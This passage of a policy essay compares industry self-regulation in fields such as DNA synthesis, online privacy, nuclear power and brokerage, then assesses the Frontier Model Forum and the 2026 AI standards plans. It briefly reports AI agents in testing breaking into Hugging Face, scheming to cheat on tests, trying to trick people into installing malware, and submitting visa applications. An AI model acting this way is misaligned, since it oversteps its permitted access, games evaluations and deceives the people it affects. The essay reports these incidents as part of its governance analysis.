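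The German association's members agreed that biologists with doctorates would examine suspicious orders, for up to two hours each. This was expensive, since the average order was worth about $10,000. In 2009 an American group proposed an automated check, which was expected to be cheaper but less effective. The German association met that October to settle the text of its agreement, while American officials and the drug company AstraZeneca, a major customer, observed. AstraZeneca wanted its suppliers to regulate themselves but didn't say how strictly.

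The German companies adopted the stricter version. Within weeks two large Chinese makers promised to follow it, presumably to keep their western customers, and the big American companies announced nearly identical rules. In late November, after heavy lobbying by American firms, the US government issued non-binding guidelines that relied on computers alone. Executives began to argue that they already did more than the government wanted, and talks on further private standards practically stopped.

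This can count against the thesis, because the industry went further than the government asked, which firms shouldn't do if they act only to forestall a law. It can also count in favor, because the firms did this while officials were still considering rules and lost interest once they knew those rules would be mild. Maurer concludes that governments should let private standards develop alongside public ones for as long as possible, because a weak public rule can stop a stronger private one from developing.

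Maurer's theory also suggests why DNA makers were unusually open to pressure. A terrorist needs to obtain a dangerous sequence only once, so a supplier faces much the same risk whether it fills ten orders or 10,000. The risk acts like a fixed cost, and a small supplier that loses its big customers can't reduce it by selling less.

In *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Maurer writes that industry self-governance seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. This rule is too narrow, since nuclear utilities and game publishers don't fit it, but it does explain why buyers can't generally replace a regulator. Buyers also have to care how suppliers behave, and when they do, it is usually because their own customers might switch brands.

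Eisner objects that no market works without the state. Law creates companies, enforces their contracts and decides who pays for an accident, so pressure from buyers and insurers always depends on public rules. This is true, but it doesn't support the strong form of the claim, which can be tested only if it refers to a credible threat rather than to courts and company law in general.

### Herders and diamond dealers

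Some groups have kept their own rules for centuries without a regulator or a big customer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

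Courts and governments were involved in some of Ostrom's cases. Around Los Angeles, cities and companies that shared the same groundwater sued one another, then negotiated how much each could pump. A judge made the settlement binding, and an official monitored the pumping. One of Ostrom's conditions for success is that governments accept the users' right to make rules, which requires much less of a state than threatening to replace those rules.

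The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described a similar arrangement among New York's diamond dealers in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of the Diamond Dealers Club took disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. If a dealer refused to pay an award, the club displayed his name for other dealers to see and could expel him. Few dealers could risk that, because the trade runs on credit and trust. Bernstein later found much the same system among American cotton merchants. Courts would enforce the arbitrators' awards, but the merchants seldom needed to ask.

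Repeated dealing can thus create lasting pressure, contrary to the third premise. But Ostrom's herders were protecting their own pasture, and Bernstein's dealers were protecting one another from fraud, so the people who enforced the rules were also the people the rules protected. The neighbours of a chemical plant don't belong to the chemical association and can't enforce its code by refusing to do business with its members. These cases are therefore weak evidence about codes that protect outsiders, unless harm to outsiders also hurts the whole industry, as a nuclear accident does.

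### When the threat to regulate privacy faded

American internet companies founded several privacy programmes between 1997 and 2000, while Congress and the FTC were considering whether to regulate them. Online sales had grown from about $3 billion in 1997 to $9 billion in 1998, according to the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999). In that report the agency still preferred to let the industry try to regulate itself, but in 2000 it asked Congress for a law. Congress passed no general privacy law, and in October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws.

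*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traced what happened to the programmes. The last two in the table had a government role from the start.

| Programme | Began | Members or backers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | 14 companies that sold personal data | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Over 60 companies and associations | No substantive activity reported after 2001 |
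| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | Better Business Bureaus | 244 companies by 2000; stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 advertising companies | Two members by 2002; revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | IBM, Ford, AT&T and others | Handed over its work in 2002 |
| Safe Harbor for European data | 2000 | US Commerce Department | Still running in 2011, with poor compliance |
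| Children's privacy safe harbours | After a 1998 law | FTC | Still running in 2011, with few participants |

The Network Advertising Initiative is the most telling case. Its members tracked people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them, and promised to let people opt out. Opting out required accepting a small file called an opt-out cookie, which was easy to delete by accident. The group's rules required audits of its members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that any took place. The group assigned complaints to TRUSTe, a company that was briefly a member itself. TRUSTe published less and less about the complaints, and stopped reporting on them in 2006.

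When the FTC took up online advertising again in 2007, several companies joined the initiative or said they would. In 2008 the initiative drafted new principles and asked for public comment, which it had never done for the original ones.

Many online advertising companies also closed or merged in the dot-com crash after 2000, so the initiative would probably have lost members even if the threat of legislation had not faded. But the crash doesn't explain why those that remained stopped reporting on complaints, or why others joined just as the FTC's interest returned.

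Gellman and Dixon are less convincing about the Individual Reference Services Group, whose members sold information for finding and identifying people. The group said in September 2001 that a financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, had made its rules unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive, because the act covered financial institutions and had passed almost two years earlier. However, the FTC's rules under the act limited the resale of personal details from credit bureaus, an important source for the group's members. The group had sued to overturn those rules and lost in April 2001. The law therefore now covered at least part of what the group's own code had covered, and the members no longer had much reason to pay for the rest.

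The BBBOnLine seal doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. It had the most demanding rules of the industry programmes, with outside verification and a public record of disputes, and it outlasted the threat of legislation by about six years. But only a tiny share of online companies joined. Gellman and Dixon suspect its strictness put others off.

Gellman and Dixon also left out TRUSTe's privacy seal, which survived and became a for-profit business in 2008, because it had changed so much. Including it would have made the record look somewhat less bleak, although one 2006 analysis found that sites with the seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites in general. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* concludes that programmes designed mainly to avoid regulation, with little role for consumers, will go on failing, but it does not reject all self-regulation. Rubinstein, in *Privacy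 and Regulatory Innovation*, reports a similar complaint from critics, that companies have had too little incentive to take part, and looks for alternatives to purely voluntary codes.

The two government-backed programmes lasted longer than most of the others, but only one had an active regulator. Under Safe Harbor, American companies certified each year that they met privacy standards agreed with the European Commission. Three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many did not meet them, and the Commerce Department neither audited the companies nor required anyone else to. In 2010 German regulators told companies to check an American partner's compliance for themselves. The children's programmes had to apply standards set by law, and the FTC approved each programme and brought cases of its own. Few companies joined, since they had to obey the same law either way.

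### A regulator who stays and a threat that passes

The third premise requires lasting pressure, but a threat of legislation usually fades. The bill dies at the end of the session, and its sponsor moves on. Annual factory inspections by an agency are a different kind of pressure, and a study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel separates the two better than histories of single industries can.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities then improved their compliance.

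Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, where the public most needed the programme to work, were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of state pressure. Short and Toffel explain them by motive. A company that volunteers may come to see compliance as its own responsibility, while one that signs under threat may do just enough to remove the threat. Regular inspection supports the willing company, partly because it also catches competitors who cheat.

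The result on threats has another possible explanation. Reluctant companies may sign up only when threatened, while those that sign up unprompted were probably more willing all along. The threat could then be associated with broken promises without causing them. It might have done some good if it got a little effort from companies that would otherwise have made none. Under either explanation, legislators need to check promises made under threat more closely than those made freely.

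The study also covered individual facilities that already had to obey a law. An industry code adopted to forestall a law has no such law behind it, and often no inspectors. Short and Toffel's evidence therefore applies much better to the nuclear utilities, which the NRC went on inspecting, than to cigarette advertising.

### Agreements in Europe

European research gives more support to the idea that threats work, at least for getting agreements started. Héritier and Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008) examined voluntary environmental agreements in the plastics and paper industries. In technical fields like these, a ministry that doesn't know how much plastic a factory could recycle may prefer to threaten legislation and let the industry work out the answer.

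Héritier and Eckert found that the prospect of European legislation helped bring about the agreements, and they treat a credible threat as the main condition for success. But the two industries faced different costs. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, so promising to recycle more of it cost them less than a similar promise would cost many other manufacturers. Whether an industry adopts a code depends on the cost as well as the threat, and two industries are too few to separate their effects.

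On this account, the very credible threat in the European freight case should have worked, but it failed. Researchers had named control over the private negotiations as another condition for success, and Meyer notes that the Commission, the European Parliament and the member governments had an unusual amount of it.

### Which cases get remembered

Few people outside freight transport have heard of Meyer's case, while the Hollywood code and the nuclear institute are famous. Historians tend to write about codes that lasted or collapsed in public, and codes that faded quietly leave little evidence behind. For example, the website of the Privacy Leadership Initiative later carried an unrelated item on whether microwave popcorn causes lung disease.

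Studying only the codes that lasted can make threats look more effective than they are. Suppose industries write 100 codes, 90 of them under threat of legislation, and one in five lasts whether or not there was a threat. Then 18 of the 20 lasting codes began with a threat, even though threats did nothing to make codes last.

Histories of failure have the opposite bias, because an author explaining why self-regulation fails has less reason to look for unremarkable codes that work. Maurer chose six of the best-studied private standards, so that sample too probably contains more successes than a random one would.

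A fair sample would start from threats of regulation, whether or not they led to a code. A researcher could choose one country and a period of, say, 20 years, and list every industry that faced a committee hearing on a hostile bill, a draft rule or a warning of prosecution, including those that lobbied their way out, ignored the threat or saw the law passed. Private threats would be the hardest to trace. The researcher would add similar industries that faced no threat, and record for each industry whether a public agency was already inspecting its firms and whether buyers or insurers could punish them. The study would have to continue for about ten years after each threat ended, and measure the harm the industry caused as well as how many firms joined its self-regulatory scheme.

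Without such a sample, nobody can say how often a threat produces a code that works. But a real counterexample counts however the cases were selected, and timber is close enough to one to reject the claim that self-governance always needs the state behind it. After governments failed to agree on any standards, buyers imposed costly ones on part of the timber industry, and those standards were still spreading two decades later.

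The weak form of the claim holds up, though it should be about supervision more than threats. A threat of legislation is often enough to start a code, but the privacy programmes suggest that it can't sustain an expensive one after legislators lose interest. Someone outside the firms has to keep checking on them and be able to penalise those that cheat. A console maker can do this for game ratings, and a supermarket can do it for its suppliers. Where customers are scattered and the people at risk never buy the product, usually either a public agency does it or nobody does.

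## The Frontier Model Forum compared with earlier industry bodies

An epidemic that someone started with the help of an AI model could kill people who have never used one. AI companies' customers have little reason to protect everyone else from that risk, so this looks like an industry that a public agency has to inspect. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' main joint safety body, supports research and passes on warnings, but it doesn't inspect its members.

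### Five days after the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, protect the models from theft, and tell one another how users were getting round safeguards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, which gave them a place to share this information. They had presumably started planning it before the announcement.

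Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the commitments did not specify how test results would affect decisions to release a model. They also questioned how much force the commitments would have without legislation. But they thought the White House's approval might ease fears that antitrust law would prevent rivals from cooperating on safety.

The American legislation under discussion at the time was vague. Two senators had proposed a bill on AI and biological weapons, but it would only have required a study of the danger. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had set out general aims for a law but had not produced a draft. The European Parliament had gone further, voting in June for a version of the AI Act that imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

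Even a weak threat of legislation could have justified the Forum, because it cost so little. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, or $500,000 for each of its six members if they paid equally. If a strict law would cost a company $1 billion, the fee would pay for itself by cutting the law's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. Joining the Forum is therefore very weak evidence of how much a company feared legislation.

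### Members, money and work

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee. The Forum's homepage names only the four founders, but its membership page lists all six companies. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

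To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models. The Forum's *Our mission* defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can be some months behind the leaders and still qualify. The Forum's *Membership* adds that members must publicly acknowledge the risks, support outside research and have a safety review that can delay a release. They must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

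These criteria should keep out companies that want to hide a poor record, as some chemical firms may have done in Responsible Care. But they also leave the most careless developers outside, where the Forum has no influence on them.

The Forum is a non-profit with the legal form that American trade associations use. Each member has a seat on its board. The six directors named in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) were mostly policy staff, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance doesn't include one.

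By 2026 the Forum had five workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks. The last covers the documents in which companies define dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model reaches them. The Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July, according to the list in its *Publications*. Their subjects ranged from measuring the computing power used in training to security for AI agents.

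The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

The Forum's most distinctive achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all its members signed in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. It covers three kinds of information:

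- vulnerabilities, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at designing weapons or acting without human control.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves what to share. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer, but it gives no figures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

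### The Forum beside INPO

| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Common fate | Strong | Partial, and probably limited to catastrophes |
| Power to exclude | Indirect, through the utilities' insurer | None over anything a lab needs |
| Inspection by outsiders to the firm | A team of about 20 every two years (2010) | None of its own |
| Grades seen by peers | Chief executives learn every site's grade | No grades |
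| Sanctions | Pressure on executives and boards, insurance, referral to the NRC | No published penalties |
| Separation from lobbying | Does not act as the industry's advocate | Policy against lobbying, but a board mostly of policy staff |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | No federal agency with similar power over models |

A disaster at one nuclear plant could have closed the others, and the other plants' owners had little to gain from it because they mostly served separate regions. A business that loses faith in one AI company can often move to another within days, so a lab's failure could help its rivals unless it frightened the government into stopping them all.

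Suppose a halt would cost each rival 100, and without one each would gain customers worth 10. A rival then expects to lose from the disaster only if the chance of a halt is above about 9%. An AI-assisted epidemic might well make a halt that likely, but a leak of users' conversations almost certainly wouldn't, and would probably just send some of those users to rivals.

Labs therefore have more reason to care about one another's precautions against catastrophe than about those against smaller failures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program similarly seems to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution. Neglecting small failures makes large ones harder to prevent, because a small failure is often the only warning of a large one, as the trouble at Davis-Besse was before Three Mile Island.

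A government might also hesitate to halt the whole AI industry, because other businesses depend on its products and American officials would worry about falling behind China. Officials could instead shut down only the lab at fault, and its rivals would gain customers.

Some evidence suggests that the labs feel a common danger. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working with its two main rivals on a standards body, as public fear of AI grew. But the labs may have been trying to avoid legislation, even if they did not expect a disaster at one lab to hurt the others.

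*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. That is a good reason to study nuclear liability law, but a lab owes nothing for a rival's disaster, whereas American reactor owners have to contribute when another owner's accident exceeds its insurance.

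**Power to exclude.** A lab can sell its models without belonging to the Forum. It would mainly miss the members' warnings, and withholding those from a careless lab would make the public less safe. If the Forum succeeds in extending its sharing to non-members, it will have even less to withhold from labs it excludes.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, rent out much of the computing power used to train and run AI models, and could in theory refuse to serve developers that ignored a safety code. But they would lose revenue, and a joint refusal would invite the kind of antitrust case that the dress manufacturers' guild lost in 1941. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law even for sharing security information, so a boycott seems unlikely any time soon.

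**Inspection.** The Forum expects its members to support outside evaluations and has published a technical report on them, but it sends no inspectors, partly because of its budget. An INPO inspection took about 20 people up to six weeks, so inspecting six labs every two years would need about seven full-time staff. At $400,000 each, they would cost $2.8 million a year, nearly all of the Forum's revenue. Its members could easily afford that, so the greater obstacle is probably whether they would let inspectors in.

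INPO's inspections also give its warnings more weight, because inspectors can check whether a plant has acted on them. A lab that receives a warning through the Forum can ignore it without anyone finding out.

The Forum has suggested which biological safety test results companies should publish, show only to trusted experts or keep private, but it doesn't rank the companies on those results. INPO's grades for nuclear plants work because they reach people who control budgets. Claims Journal (2010) quotes Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, as saying he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant, but "less so" at two of his coal-fired units. A policy director on the Forum's board may be well informed but probably can't delay a product.

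**Sanctions.** The Forum's published criteria include no penalty for a member that stops meeting them. The Forum could presumably ask the company to leave, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't stop it from releasing a model. INPO rarely needed its strongest sanctions, and Claims Journal credits INPO's success to chief executives and private peer review rather than federal authority or penalties. But at Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings achieved little until the NRC had shut the plant, which suggests that federal authority did matter.

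The Forum comes closest to INPO in its policy against lobbying. This policy should make it easier to discuss a member's weaknesses than in a body that also had to defend that member in Congress. But the policy is hard to follow. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information, which include the Forum's, instead of creating new ones. This may be sensible advice, but it favours the organisation he runs.

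As of June 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically governing frontier models, according to Legis1, which follows Congress. That month President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to these models. Sharing information with officials was also voluntary and could be informal, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

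California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before a release, whereas a reactor's owner needs it before starting the reactor. The labs disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

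### Competition, technology and secrets

Former INPO head James Ellis thought utilities were easy to organise because they competed little, used much the same technology and had few secrets. AI labs meet only the second condition, since they build their models in broadly similar ways. A jailbreak written for one model often works on another, so a warning from one lab is useful to the rest.

Because labs compete for customers, a lab stands to lose much more by following a common rule than a utility did. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs in 1985 kept its customers and could usually recover the cost from them. A lab that delays a model for three months of extra tests may lose customers to a rival that releases on time. If every lab in the Forum waited, none would fall behind another member, but each would be tempted to release slightly earlier than the others. Developers outside the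 Forum could also use the delay to catch up.

Secrecy is just as serious an obstacle. INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities because there was little for them to steal. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI could learn how OpenAI trains its models, which might be worth more to Google than any safety lesson. Outside auditors would reduce this risk, but they would know less about current methods unless they had recently worked at a lab.

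The labs have one advantage in being so few. INPO had to bring together 26 chief executives in 2010, while the Forum has only a handful of members. Each company can therefore see whether the others are doing their share, and each is large enough for its own conduct to affect the chance of a law.

AI also changes faster than reactor technology. A reactor inspected in 2008 was much the same machine in 2010, but a lab may replace its best model several times in two years. AI inspectors would have to focus on how a company makes decisions, or visit far more often.

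### Aviation and other regulated industries

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about what the Forum could learn from older industries. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments of voluntary schemes. They use these lessons to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They address the Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a larger group that a government institute organised. They argue that voluntary schemes can generally use the labs' expertise and money to reduce risks without overburdening the labs.

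The main weakness of Simpson and colleagues' study is its choice of industries. They picked two in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so the study can't show how often such bodies succeed. Both industries also had a powerful regulator. The paper came out in January 2025, two months before the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement, so it has no evidence on how well the agreement works.

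American aviation shows how a regulator can encourage people to share information. Pilots can report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes, but only because the regulator could otherwise punish them. The Forum can promise its members confidentiality, but it can't offer the same incentive because it has no penalty to waive.

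A RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American regimes that make firms follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It is about protecting AI models from theft and misuse, which is narrower than safety in general. Mitch and colleagues found that these regimes need four things: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security. The Forum has expertise and publishes recommended practices, but it has no way to verify compliance and no means of enforcement.

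The RAND researchers then compared four possible approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps burden on firms low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

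The Forum most resembles the last approach. To reach the third, it would need outside audits, a public register of certified companies and the power to remove companies from it. Even then, Mitch and colleagues expect an industry body to keep its standards lenient so that companies would join. They add that companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about schemes that don't yet exist, but they fit the history of Responsible Care and the cigarette code fairly well.

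### Judging the Forum by its own aims

The Forum's three stated tasks are to identify good practices, support research and help people share information. It never claimed to be an inspectorate, and it is a little unfair to judge it as one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, by contrast, calls INPO a "private regulatory bureaucracy". A closer comparison is with the information-sharing centres that banks, electricity companies and other industries use to warn one another about cyberattacks, and those centres don't grade their members either.

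By this standard the Forum has done some useful work. Its fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Companies and regulators can both use it to check new models. Each company would have had less reason to pay for such a test alone, since its rivals benefit from it too.

Sharing warnings is also a much smaller burden for a lab than delaying a product. Suppose that preparing a warning takes one lab 2 units of work and saves each of the other five 1 unit. The group saves 3 units overall, but the sender loses 2, so each lab would rather receive warnings than write them. With only six members, though, the others would soon notice a company that never contributed, and could stop helping it. New York's diamond dealers kept order without a regulator in roughly this way.

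Outsiders can't tell whether the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange warnings is working, because the main evidence is the Forum's own account. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchange each year, how many members contribute, and how long recipients take to fix the problems, without revealing details that would help an attacker.

The defence also limits what the companies can claim for the Forum. If it exists only for research and sharing information, membership is no evidence that anyone is checking a lab's conduct, and legislators shouldn't treat it as a substitute for a law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, are planning a separate standards body, so they seem to accept that the industry needs more than the Forum.

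## The planned AI standards authority and the strength of the threat behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their standards body, whereas industries usually write their own codes to limit government involvement. By late September 2026 the three companies were planning to go ahead without federal oversight, because a draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

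### From July to September 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms. The Straits Times reported that he expected the industry to pay most of the cost, because the tests would need top specialists and a lot of computing power.

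The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times later reported that the company had ignored staff's security concerns months earlier, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state measures on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They mentioned agents that schemed to cheat on tests and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

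According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three labs were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. Gold notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

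On 24 September The Information reported that the labs had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The labs had not said how the body would enforce any of this. By early December it had apparently not launched.

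### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Most reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", since he prefers that name for AI in general, Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Each company agreed to:

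- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team enough authority to oversee those controls
- hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work
- set up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

The White House announced no way of enforcing these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The text does contain a mild threat that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

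The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They promised to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

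Dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the audit. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and it will write those standards itself. The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors but may not exist by then, which would leave each company to judge whether its own auditor is competent and independent.

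The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing the agreement has to a supervisor. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw FINRA as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Like Senator Feinstein's "or we will" in 2017, the warning names no penalty.

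### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model has much more power than either AI arrangement. Since 1934 the SEC has governed American financial markets partly through self-regulatory organisations (SROs). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026) shows, in its account of FINRA, how much of the model's power comes from the law.

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for customers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

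FINRA writes the detailed rules, but the SEC can reject or change them. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major one first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Passing a law would usually take far longer, and AI companies may need new tests several times a year.

FINRA's staff monitor and examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The power to bar firms is very strong because a firm cannot resign from FINRA and keep trading, unlike Lorillard, which kept selling cigarettes after leaving the cigarette code.

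This system has still failed badly at times. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices of many shares at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid about $125 extra. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

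Bernie Madoff's firm was also a FINRA member while he ran an enormous fraud, which was exposed in 2008. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. But the SEC had also missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so a second layer of supervision doesn't necessarily catch what the first one misses. Critics also complain that FINRA is not open enough, that it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack protections they would have against the government.

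### What the AI plan has and lacks

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Three founders; no law makes others join | Six companies, voluntary |
| Who reviews the rules | SEC | No government body | Nobody; each company sets its own standards |
| Checks | FINRA's own examinations | Outside auditors it certifies | An auditor each company hires |
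| Penalties | Fines, repayments, suspensions, bars | Not set out | None announced |
| Appeals | FINRA, SEC, federal court | Not set out | None |
| Money | Industry fees | Probably the industry | Each company pays its own costs |

The planned authority would do some of the same work as FINRA, but without the law that makes firms obey FINRA. It could withdraw an auditor's certificate, which might embarrass the auditor's client, but the client could keep selling its models. The certificate would matter more if large customers or the federal government bought only from labs with certified auditors, much as European supermarkets made their suppliers meet food standards. None of the reported plans includes such a requirement.

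Insurers could also refuse to cover an uncertified lab, but Thomas, a Harvard law student, doubts that they know enough about AI to judge one. In cybersecurity, after decades of failure, they have recently made customers take basic precautions such as installing software updates on time, but judging a new frontier model is much harder. Private insurers also struggle to cover catastrophes. The American nuclear pool offers only $500 million per policy, while a single airliner may be covered for $750 million to $2 billion.

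Thomas proposes a law to fill these gaps. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require companies to join an SRO if they exceeded certain thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending. The Frontier Model Forum could become that SRO. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties.

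In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The lab must then submit further test results before releasing the model, and reduce the danger if the results are poor. If the lab releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and fine the lab. The agency can go to court if the SRO does nothing.

The main argument for this design is that if every American lab has to run the same safety tests, none of them loses customers to another by running them. Anthropic dropped one of its safety guarantees in 2026 because, it said, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Standards Authority could assure its members that the other members are running the same tests, but not that Meta or xAI are. Neither arrangement would bind Chinese developers working from China.

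### Supporters and critics of the voluntary route

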